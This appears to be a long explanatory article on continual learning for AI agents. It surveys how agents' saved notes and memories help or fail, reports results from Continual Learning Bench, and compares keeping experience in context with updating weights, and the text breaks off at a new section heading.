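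OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own servers, keeps its instructions in text files that it can edit. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), citing the official documentation from February, reports that OpenClaw puts these files into the model's context on every turn, so the agent always has them at hand, as Otto has his notebook. By default, though, the software cuts off each file at 20,000 characters, and the rest of a longer file never reaches the model.

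### How notes go wrong

Some notes are wrong from the start, often because the agent has drawn too broad a lesson from a few tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research with data, describes an agent that learned to choose the simplest of several solutions with nearly equal scores. On a new task, it therefore removed variables that the task depended on. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) similarly found that reusing experience between AI research tasks worked when agents had extracted a general principle, but failed when they misapplied a tactic from the first task or relied on a shortcut that had worked only because of how that task was scored.

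A bad note can also produce more bad notes, because the agent follows it and then draws lessons from the result. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that letting a memory grow without limit harms performance, as errors spread through it.

A correct note can become outdated. If the clerk's firm stops booking delivery charges with the goods, the assistant's old note about them will be wrong, but a search for notes on delivery charges will still find it. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) distinguishes whether a memory is relevant to a task from whether its assumptions still hold.

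Retrieval can return a note written for a different kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a repair rule from errors at the boundaries of a range, such as a loop that stops one item too early. If the agent keeps all its notes in one store, the rule may appear in its prompt when it fixes a program that puts items in the wrong order.

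A summary may keep a decision but lose the reason for it. Suppose the firm is withholding payment from a courier until they settle a dispute over damaged goods, and the assistant's summary says only "Don't approve this courier's invoices". Once the dispute is over, nothing in the note indicates that the instruction no longer applies. The blog post on Codex warns that its default summaries favour brevity, and recommends telling the software which kinds of knowledge to preserve. Repeated revision adds to the risk. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes in one go from a whole collection of experience with notes that it revises batch by batch.

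These failures can outweigh the benefits. *XferAgent* (2026) tested its own memory system and several rivals on GAIA, a question-answering benchmark. With one of the two models tested, the agent did worse with every rival system than with no memory. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, says that stored experience rarely builds on itself in practice, and argues that a note's value depends on what the agent is doing when it receives the note.

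### Related and unrelated tasks

Notes are more likely to help when later tasks resemble earlier ones, but many tests don't control this similarity. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) control it in *AGENTCL*, which covers coding, in-depth research and reasoning about language. In the "compositional" sequences, early tasks yield partial solutions, evidence or procedures that the agent can reuse later. The "naive" sequences don't guarantee any reusable material. Shu and colleagues also built a memory system, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills after filtering out unreliable experiences.

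Memory designs were hard to tell apart on the naive sequences, but the compositional sequences showed more clearly which designs helped an agent learn. On naive sequences and on separate test problems, notes often helped little and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

Shu and colleagues report a best coding accuracy of 66.7 per cent on the compositional sequence and 44.5 per cent on the naive one. The two sequences contain different problems, some of which may be easier, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of notes. Scores on a separate set of coding problems are easier to compare. The best was 71.7 per cent after the compositional sequence and 70.8 per cent after the naive one, so for the top systems, practice on closely related tasks made almost no difference to later problems outside the sequence.

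Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, examined what happens when an agent moves from one type of task to another. Their agent, a fixed-weight model with a searchable memory, practised on 200 tasks of type A and then 200 of type B. They tested it on 100 new tasks and calculated

forward transfer = success on B after practising A and then B − success on B after practising only B

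A negative result means that experience with A hurt performance on B. In ALFWorld, A was "put an object somewhere" and B was "put a clean object somewhere". In BabyAI, a simple grid world, A combined going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, while B was finding an object. The agent saved either full records of its attempts or about three general lessons from each.

| Environment | What the agent saved | No memory | Practice on B | Practice on A, then B | Forward transfer |
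|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Full records | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Lessons | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI | Full records | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI | Lessons | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

In ALFWorld, full records were by far the best form of memory as long as the type of task stayed the same. After the type changed, the agent sometimes retrieved a record of putting away an object without washing it first. Success fell by 26.1 points on tasks the agent couldn't do without memory, but rose by 4.6 points on tasks it could. Even so, an agent with records of both types of task did 17 points better than one with no memory.

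Learning B could also make the agent worse at A, even though its weights hadn't changed and it hadn't deleted any notes. The clearest case was in BabyAI, when the agent stored each lesson as a separate note. Practice on B filled the memory with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and memory searches began to return this advice instead of the older notes. Success on A fell by 10 points. The effect resembles catastrophic forgetting, but the old lessons were still in memory and a better search could have found them. When the agent stored all the lessons from each task together, its success on A didn't fall.

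Separate notes also produced the highest forward transfer in the study. Experience with A raised the agent's success on B by 15 points, from 32 to 47 per cent. But the agent scored 49 per cent on B with no memory, so the experience with A had mostly made up for the harm done by the notes on B.

The study was small, with one pair of task types in each environment and two runs of each experiment, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. It also used a basic keyword search. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method that groups similar notes and retrieves one typical note from each relevant group. A method like this could stop repetitive notes from crowding out the rest.

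### The argument that better notes are enough

Supporters expect most of these problems to shrink as models get better at writing and using notes. They argue that good notes, together with a new model every few months, can do nearly everything people want from in-weight learning. One name for this approach is "prosaic continual learning".

After each task, a model could write short notes that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can open when needed. If it reserves half of a million-token context window for notes and adds 2,000 tokens a day, it will run out of room after 250 days, or later if many of the notes only point to the documentation. By then, its developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them and continue.

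Developers could also train models to take better notes. They could have a model write notes after a task, give the notes to a fresh copy, and reward the model according to how well the copy does. Some of the copy's tasks would be unrelated to the original one, so that it also learns when to ignore the notes. A penalty for length would keep the notes short.

According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context. In *ExpGraph*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep an agent's experience outside the model, partly because training the model further on that experience becomes increasingly inflexible.

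There is also evidence that poor notes have been holding agents back. *Exploring the Pre-conditions for Memory-Learning Agents* tested Agent Workflow Memory with leading open models and found that the models' own notes hardly helped. With notes from a stronger GPT model, their success rates rose by 64 to 87 per cent. The open models could evidently use good notes but not write them, a weakness that better models might overcome.

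The argument relies on changes to the weights, but the developer makes them when it trains the next model, and that training doesn't have to include anything from the clerk's office. The argument also assumes that an assistant can put what it needs to know into words. That seems realistic for booking rules, but less so for an editor's sense of when a paragraph is too long.

### Information and ability

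A common objection is that notes give a model information without making it more capable. A chess player with a list of an opponent's favourite openings will win more games against that opponent but is no better at chess. Similarly, an assistant with notes might know what this firm does but be no better at understanding accounts until the next model arrives.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) offers some support for the objection. An agent wrote skills based on verified records of its work, and other runs then used them. The skills raised success by 5.0 points on tasks the first agent had sometimes passed, but by only 0.6 points on tasks it had never passed. However, each group had only about 30 tasks, and the uncertainty in the two figures overlaps. None of the skills came from tasks the agent had never passed, so the result may only show that it had nothing to write down about them.

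Other results suggest that notes can help an agent do things it couldn't do before. In one ALFWorld scenario in the same study, a small version of GPT-6 passed 6 of 9 attempts with a skill from a different scenario and none of 9 without it. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) had agents practise basic tasks and then attempt tasks that combined three to six basic actions. The experience substantially improved their performance even on combinations they could barely manage without it.

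*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes an agent that, without notes, made 96 tool calls on a difficult office task and still failed. With a saved procedure for calculating revenue per head, it passed in 11 calls. One could say that the notes gave the agent information, namely the procedure, or that they gave it a new ability, since it could now do the task. The same ambiguity arises when people learn long division, which is also a procedure that can be written down. The objection is more convincing if "ability" means something broader, such as being better at tasks that none of the notes cover.

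### Controls for testing the objection

The objection is easier to test if we compare the agent's own notes with substitutes, such as another agent's notes. If both agents use the same fixed-weight model, swapping notes written in the same office would prove nothing, because a fresh copy with the notes is the same system as the one that wrote them. For the clerk's assistant, the useful comparison is with notes that the same model wrote at a different firm. If these help just as much, the notes probably contain general bookkeeping advice that the model could have produced without any experience, and the improvement is prompt-driven behaviour.

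Giving the notes to a different model tests how much of the lesson is in the text. *VibeMemBench* (2026) takes verified experience from one coding model and gives it to five others. If they improve too, the notes are useful to more than the model that wrote them. But as with the game manuals that GPT-5.6 wrote for a smaller model, such an improvement would be only weak evidence of how well the receiving model learns from its own experience.

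Another substitute is a set of irrelevant notes of the same length. Extra text can distract a model or prompt it to take more care, whatever the text is about. VibeMemBench controls for this by replacing the saved records in its comparison runs while keeping the amount of context fixed. If the assistant files invoices as well with ten pages about a firm's holiday policy as it does with its own notes, it hasn't learned anything about invoices from those notes.

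The test tasks should also be ones the agent can't solve by copying a saved answer. In *Learning by Doing*, runs that read a skill written for the same task passed far more often than runs that read only other skills, although the first group's tasks were also easier. The clerk could test the assistant with an invoice unlike any it has seen, such as one for a partial delivery and a software subscription that runs into the next year. The assistant would have to combine several notes to file it correctly.

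If the assistant does better on invoices like this with its own notes than with either substitute, it has learned from experience to do something it couldn't do before. A critic who still says the model itself must improve would need evidence that training its weights on the same experience makes it better at tasks the notes don't help with.

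## Continual Learning Bench: measuring improvement from experience

A tester can also erase everything an agent has kept from earlier work and measure how much worse it performs. *Continual Learning Bench*, by Parth Asawa and colleagues, makes this comparison for twelve systems on six series of related problems. None of the systems changed its weights. The best one closed about a quarter of the gap between its score without experience and the highest possible score.

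Most evaluations don't allow this comparison because they test a system on separate problems at release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in a position paper that such tests don't capture how a system's behaviour changes as it keeps learning.

### Problems that experience can help with

In a talk on *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa explained why letting a model keep its earlier answers in context doesn't turn an existing test into a test of learning. Asawa used the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its problems are unrelated, so solving one hardly helps with the next. If a model's score stayed flat, it could mean that the model can't learn or that there was nothing to learn. A model that scored well throughout was probably already good at mathematics.

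Asawa and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a task. It must have headroom, meaning that every system starts well below the best possible score because it lacks knowledge that general training can't supply. The problems must have a shared latent structure, meaning unstated regularities that run through the series. And each problem must produce information that helps with later ones, such as an error message, a failed test or a look at an opponent's cards. Two or three specialists then checked that each task resembled real work and that early discoveries would be useful later.

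| Task | Problems | What there is to discover | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | How a database of product reviews is organized | Correct answers with few queries |
| Software repairs | 19 | Where things are in two open-source projects | Working repairs in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | An accurate map of the frequencies in use |
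| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | Winnings |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates for different products and cities | Accurate five-year forecasts |
| Survival estimates | 20 | What affects survival in a fictional disease | Better estimates than the current study's average |

### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

In the database task, the agent is in much the same position as a newly hired data engineer. It answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, using ten tables covering office products, electronics and musical instruments. It gets no description of the tables, but it can run up to 15 queries per question to explore them. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used ÷ 15), and a wrong answer scores 0.

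The column names are abbreviations such as "prc" for price, which is in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Electronics has no table of product attributes, so a query that works for guitars can fail for headphones. The database also contains traps, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30 per cent of office products.

In one question, the agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. If it has already learned which table to use and that a 1 in the column "vrf" marks a verified purchase, it needs only one query and scores 0.93. Otherwise, it would first need two or three queries to find this out.

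After question 20 the database changes, as a company's might when it moves to a new system. According to the written account of the benchmark, the agent must detect this for itself, but Asawa said in the talk that the model is told about the migration. Either way, the agent has to work out which of its old beliefs still hold. One table has a new name, so a query that uses the old name produces an error. Other changes are harder to notice because they produce no error. For example, Electronics has a new column with updated prices, but the old column is still there, so an agent that keeps using it gets a plausible wrong answer.

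### Calculating the gain

The gain on a problem is the system's score in a stateful run, in which it keeps its earlier experience, minus the same system's score in a stateless run, in which the testers reset it before every problem. The six tasks have different scoring scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the most that the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (stateful average − stateless average) ÷ (maximum − stateless average)

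Suppose an agent without experience answers each question in the database task correctly after nine queries, for an average score of 0.40. With experience, it averages 0.55 out of a maximum of 1.00. Its normalized gain is (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

A strong system may gain little from experience because it does well from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no memory of earlier poker hands, won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands. With all the earlier hands in its context, it won 340, a gain of 23. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 76 with experience, but its gain was 33. The difference between the two gains may be due to chance, but Sonnet was clearly the better player.

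A gain can also be large because the stateless run went badly. On the survival estimates, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain but the lowest score of the twelve systems. Its notes improved the estimates, but they were still worse than repeating the study's average for every group of patients. In the database task, stateless runs often scored zero on a question, while the same system with experience usually scored above zero. Avoiding failures is a benefit of experience, but a system can do this without getting steadily better from one question to the next. For reasons like this, Asawa recommends looking at scores, gains and costs together.

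### Results

The simplest systems kept the whole conversation in context. The notepad systems had the model update notes at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the ten most relevant, while ACE maintained a playbook of short notes. The other two systems were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
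| Full context | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full context | Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
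| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems designed to manage memory. It did beat ACE, which cost the most and gained little, and the notepad with GPT-5.4. But Mem0 matched full context with the same model at the same cost, and full context's lead over Claude Code is well within the margin of error.

Asawa tentatively suggests that extra processing can fill the context with irrelevant material, and that a model may tend not to revise what it has already written down. The tasks were also short enough to favor keeping the full context, since a system that can reread everything doesn't have to predict what will matter later.

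More capable models didn't always gain more from experience. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each task give these normalized gains:

| Task | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
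|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% | 65% | 75% | 13% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% | 7% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 0% |
| Software repairs | 23% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Survival estimates | 7% | −13% | 16% | 13% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | 0% |

Nearly half of the leading system's average score comes from the sales forecasting task. Without that task, the average would be about 16 per cent. The agent sees one shop's sales for the past year and must forecast demand at all three of the company's shops. Its files carry over from one forecast to the next, so it can collect several years of data and fit a statistical model to them. A language model with fixed weights can therefore learn by training and saving a much smaller model.

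The systems learned much less in the survival task, where they never find out how accurate their estimates were. They can learn only by comparing the studies with one another, which seems a weak form of the feedback that the benchmark requires. The specialists judged the underlying pattern learnable, but no system found it.

In poker, keeping notes made results much worse. Sonnet won 317 big blinds with no memory but only 115 with a notepad. The opponents change several times during the series, so notes about one can be wrong for the next.

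### Stability and plasticity

When a task changes partway through, a good learner keeps what is still useful (stability) and adapts to what is new (plasticity). Asawa and colleagues split each system's normalized gain into these two parts. Each task has one or more stages, such as the database before and after its migration. The gain on the first problem of a stage counts towards stability, because the system has only its older experience to rely on. The gain on the remaining problems counts towards plasticity, because by then the system has some experience of the new stage.

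Suppose an agent scores 0.40 on every database question without experience. With experience, it scores 0.40 on question 1, because it hasn't learned anything yet. It scores 0.10 on question 21, the first after the migration, because it relies on outdated information, and 0.60 on the other 38. Plasticity then contributes 31.7 per cent and stability −1.3 per cent, for a normalized gain of 30.4 per cent. The low score on question 21 barely reduces the gain because it is only one question in 40.

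A stability figure near zero can therefore just mean that few problems count towards it. The split is also rough, because an agent may use something it learned at question 5 to answer question 30, which would count as plasticity. It is safer to compare different systems on the same measure. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system, while full context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, showed almost no stability.

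### Beliefs that don't change, and beliefs that change too easily

Asawa and colleagues report that models often formed a false belief about the database early on and kept it even after learning that their answers were wrong. An agent can learn from the feedback that an answer is wrong, but not which assumption caused the error. If it uses the old price column after the migration and gets the wrong total, the cause might be the column, the units, the table or the query itself, so an agent that is confident about the column will look for the error elsewhere.

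In the sales task, an agent made the opposite mistake and overreacted to each new result, giving it more weight than what it had learned about demand in earlier years. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year, from 321 to 580. The error did little harm, since both scores were high, but a more sensible learner would have chosen a forecast in between.

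In the survival task, one agent failed to apply relevant knowledge from earlier studies. Those studies had recorded patients' family history and cognitive test results. The fifteenth study didn't, and the agent decided that patient groups defined by such variables must belong to another study. It gave all 28 of these groups the same estimates and scored close to zero. Asawa and colleagues class this as a failure of plasticity, though it looks at least as much like a failure to use old knowledge.

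Developers have begun to work on correcting memories as well as storing them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", which organizes Claude's memories and corrects mistakes in them. It is meant to help with a difficulty common to all such systems, which have to select what to remember before it is clear what will come next.

### Evidence on later models

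In late November 2026, the public leaderboard of *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original twelve systems. Its figures differ slightly from those in the paper and put Claude Code level with full-context Sonnet, at 24.1 per cent. The newest model listed, Opus 4.7, came out in April, so the ranking includes none of the models that have since scored close to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Those models could well do much better on this benchmark too.

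Lance Martin gave the database task to three Anthropic models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, which the company released in June. The models could save notes in a shared file system, according to AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* describes how each model used its notes. Sonnet 4.6 recorded failures and guesses, such as that it might have chosen the wrong price column, but rarely went back to them. Opus 4.7 flagged points it was unsure about but usually checked only about a sixth of them. Fable 5 checked up to 22 of 30 and turned the results into rules it reused.

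Better checking should help, because one wrong guess about a price column can spoil many later answers. But Martin's figures measure how carefully the models kept notes, so they are not directly comparable with the leaderboard gains.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a result closer to gain, from the card game *Slay the Spire*. Access to saved notes improved Fable 5's play three times more than Opus 4.8's. The ratio doesn't show how large either improvement was.

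The research organization Epoch AI got a more discouraging result with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game. It had AI systems play the same part of the game 10 or 30 times, encouraged them to take notes, and told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of the playthroughs. It found very little evidence of learning. Epoch AI has tested models as recent as Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the game, but in September it stopped publishing charts of how scores change with practice.

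One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI gave the systems a rulebook, a list of the cards and a map before they started. That left few facts to discover, so they would have had to get better at strategy to improve. In the database task, by contrast, a system can improve a great deal just by remembering which table is which.

### Facts and general lessons

Within a task, the stateful and stateless runs differ by design only in the experience the system has kept. If the gain is too large to be chance, that experience must have helped. The evidence is especially clear in the radio task. Without earlier scans, every system scored about 0.22, because it could report only the signals in the current scan. GPT-5.4 reached 0.51 with full context.

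But GPT-5.4 essentially needed to retain a list of frequencies, which a very simple program could keep. Gain doesn't distinguish between remembering facts like these and learning a general lesson. In the database task, an agent can save queries by remembering that electronics prices are in cents. It might also learn to check the units of any price column. Both would increase its gain, but only the habit of checking units would help with another company's database.

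The software task offers a limited way to tell these apart. The agent works on nine problems in one project and then ten in another. Knowing where the files are in the old project is useless in the new one, so an advantage immediately after the switch would suggest that the agent had learned something general about repairing software. But a single switch provides too little data to draw a conclusion.

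A better test would let an agent answer all 40 database questions and then give it a second database with different names and units. If the agent needed fewer queries than a copy with no experience, it would have learned something about exploring databases in general.

Continual-ARC, a set of grid puzzles, also prevents agents from succeeding by repeating a stored answer. Each puzzle returns later with a new input, so the old answer no longer fits but the rule behind it still applies. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026), a blog post on the results, reports that one agent retrieved saved advice on nearly every return, but that the advice was too general to save any effort. When the researchers told agents to store a working program for each puzzle, the agents avoided between 17 and 62 per cent of the effort that learning could have spared them. Such a program is more than a remembered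 answer because it works on new inputs. It solves only one type of puzzle, but it was more useful than the general advice.

### How much weight the figures can bear

Small gains on the benchmark may be due to chance. Asawa and colleagues generally ran each system five times with experience but only once without, and their margins of error don't account for luck in that single run. GPT-5.4's poker results suggest that luck could have a large effect. When the researchers reset the model before every hand, it won between about 65 and 142 big blinds, depending on the harness. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of this spread, even with their memories empty, but some of it is probably chance.

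A system also looks like a better learner if its baseline happens to be low. In the software task, Mem0 had nearly twice ACE's gain with the same model, but only because ACE did better in its stateless run. ACE also scored slightly higher than Mem0 with experience.

The maximum scores are also higher than any learner could reach. In the database task, a perfect score would require answering every question without a query. Someone who knew the database thoroughly would normally still need one, and would score about 0.93. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows every opponent's strategy from the first hand. A normalized gain of 25 per cent is therefore more than a quarter of what an ideal learner could achieve, though it is not known how much more.

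Human results would provide a better standard, particularly for the survival task, where it is unclear whether a specialist would find the pattern within 20 problems. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, is working on human baselines for some tasks, but the leaderboard had none in late November.

The tasks contain only 12 to 120 problems each, whereas an accounts clerk might process thousands of invoices in a year. Asawa wonders whether in-context learning would get worse over hundreds or thousands of problems, and believes that systems that update their weights will do better at that length in the long run, although other methods probably have a year or two of easy improvements left. The first evaluation didn't include any system that updates its weights, so its results aren't evidence for or against this prediction.

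## Keeping experience in context or in weights: direct comparisons

A fair test of context against weight updates has to give both the same tasks and the same feedback. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Keeping records of past work in the context raised the model's success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent. The better of two weight-update methods raised it to 37.0 per cent, and combining that method with the records gave the best result, 51.6 per cent. In other studies, weight updates have done far better than context, mostly because of differences in what the system had to learn.

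### Scoring each task before learning from it

The test used 109 tasks in four environments:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Code library | 22 | Repairs reported faults in xarray, an open-source project |
| File system | 21 | Writes code that operates the simulated apps of AppWorld |
| Laboratory | 22 | Measures temperatures and melting points in a text simulation |
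| Financial database | 44 | Corrects faulty database queries |

The agent makes 16 separate attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and its score is the share that succeed. The system learns from these attempts only after they are scored, by saving some of them in its context, updating its weights, or both. One or two more rounds at the same task give it extra experience but don't count toward the score. A better score on a task can therefore come only from learning on earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran every series in five random orders and compared each system with the same model reset before every task, as the gain measure does.

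The context methods put complete records of past attempts and the feedback on them into the context, up to about 76,000 tokens, without summarizing or searching them. The four versions differed in whether they kept failed attempts and in what they did when the space ran out. The best one kept only successes and stopped adding records once the context was full.

### GRPO and SDPO

Both weight-update methods train a small set of extra weights and leave the main model unchanged. They differ in how they turn an attempt into a training signal.

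Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

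Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) instead uses a copy of the model that is given the same task along with a successful attempt or, if there isn't one, feedback on the failure. Training moves the model's probabilities for each token of its original attempt towards the copy's. For example, the clerk's assistant might give "transport" an 80 per cent chance as the category for a delivery charge, while a copy given the clerk's correction puts it at 5 per cent, so training would lower the assistant's probability. SDPO provides a training signal for every token, whereas GRPO provides one number for the whole attempt, but the quality of SDPO's signal depends on how well the copy uses the extra information.

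GRPO is hard to use in an office because it needs several attempts from the same starting point. An assistant can't pay a supplier 16 times to see which payment works best, so the developer would need a realistic copy of the firm's systems for it to practice on.

### Results of the comparison

The scores below are percentages. The last three rows use the context method that did best overall.

| Method | Code library | File system | Laboratory | Database | Average |
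|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone beat GRPO alone by a wide margin in three environments. The two were level in the database environment, which had about twice as many tasks as the others. This might mean that weight updates catch up over longer series of tasks, but one environment isn't enough to tell.

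Adding GRPO to the best context method raised the average by 2.2 points, a gain small enough to be chance. But GRPO raised the average with all four context methods, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points, which is stronger evidence that it helps. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger environments, though Mirtaheri and colleagues tried each in a single order.

SDPO lowered the average when used alone and had mixed effects when combined with context. The two training methods weren't compared on equal terms, since GRPO took eight training steps per task and SDPO took three, although SDPO had more attempts to learn from.

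### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that agents with past work in the context spent fewer turns reading the library's code and surveying the laboratory, and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Their successful attempts became shorter too. One would expect these changes if the agents already knew their environments.

But the agents also skipped steps they needed for the current task. In the database, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. A past record can show which table holds the loans, but the agents still had to run a new query to find out whether it worked.

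Adding GRPO brought some of these checks back while lookups stayed low. Agents ran queries again before submitting, repeated the same test before and after editing code, and inspected the results of their actions in the apps more often. One task required splitting a $119 electricity bill among four people and requesting payment from three of them. With context alone, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded, and in one of the failures the agent requested $31.25 from each person and submitted immediately. With GRPO added, all 16 succeeded. In the one Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the agent calculated the correct share of $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting.

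The checks may not have caused the better results. In that example, the agent had the right amount before it checked anything. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest forcing or preventing checks to find out how much they matter.

Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that GRPO's reward may encourage checking because an agent that copies a familiar procedure without checking fails more often. They suggest that SDPO might lack this effect because its teacher is the same model with extra material in its context, and so may take the same shortcuts.

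In a further test, they took agents that had learned in both ways and removed either the saved records or the new weights. One such agent, with both, succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time on the code library's tasks, which it had seen before. It succeeded 32.1 per cent of the time with its new weights but no saved records, and 23.6 per cent with the records but its original weights. The agent had learned to use the two together, so neither result shows how well a system would do if it had relied on only one from the start.

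### New subjects and changed facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on a similar model, Qwen3-8B, and finds more support for weight updates. Its systems learned in stages from prepared examples rather than from their own work on a stream of tasks.

In one experiment, the model learned from 500 examples each of tool use, finance and biology, in that order. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Scores with ACE's playbook also rose and then fell. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains the weights on new examples while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the steadiest method and the only one to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

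The second experiment tested facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner would update those facts and leave the others alone. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 24 per cent, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32 to 26 per cent. SDFT's fell from about 30 to 15 per cent. GRPO improved on the changed facts without a matching loss elsewhere.

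Much of that apparent damage came from the test. Many of the "changed facts" were only edits to wording or format, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. On a cleaned-up version, SDFT no longer harmed the model's answers about unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the new facts either. Training on hundreds of the new facts with GRPO, or with a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers (also called SDPO, but different from the one above), raised the model's score only slightly, from 0.17 to about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

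GRPO did badly in a third experiment, where the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A share can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, so rewarding correct guesses often reinforced bad reasoning. SDFT got up to about 62 per cent of predictions right on reports from later years, but with only 50 test reports per year, luck could account for much of its lead over guessing.

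The study concludes that methods based on prompts alone are insufficient in most of these situations. This seems too broad a conclusion about context, because none of the eight methods searches a database of facts, which would be the obvious way to handle a fact that changes on a known date, such as the name of a city's mayor. GEPA and ACE instead condense hundreds of examples into instructions or a playbook. Both ACE and training on a stronger agent's work improved success in an experiment with chains of tasks in a simulated Gmail.

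### Using a fact in a new way

Someone who reads that Northgate Couriers delivers to the Leeds warehouse can also say who delivers there. A language model trained on that statement often can't, a weakness known as the reversal curse. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same information more flexibly when it is in the context than when they are trained on it.

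Researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts so that it couldn't rely on its earlier training. One dataset described fictional celebrities, and for those used in the test, the name always came before the description. The model had to choose the right name for a description. It was nearly always right with the dataset in its context, but almost always wrong after training on the same data, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in training.

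Context also did better when the model had to infer a third statement from two others, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The advantage was smaller in a dataset with many connected facts about each thing, where training let the model make some reversals. Neither method did well on categories the model had learned only one fact about.

Lampinen and colleagues then improved the training. They had the model read the data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training set. Training on this larger set worked about as well as keeping the data in context, and in many cases better. So weight updates fall short partly because of what the developer trains on. For the clerk's assistant, a day's corrections might make poor training data until the model has worked out what follows from them.

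### A test that weight updates won

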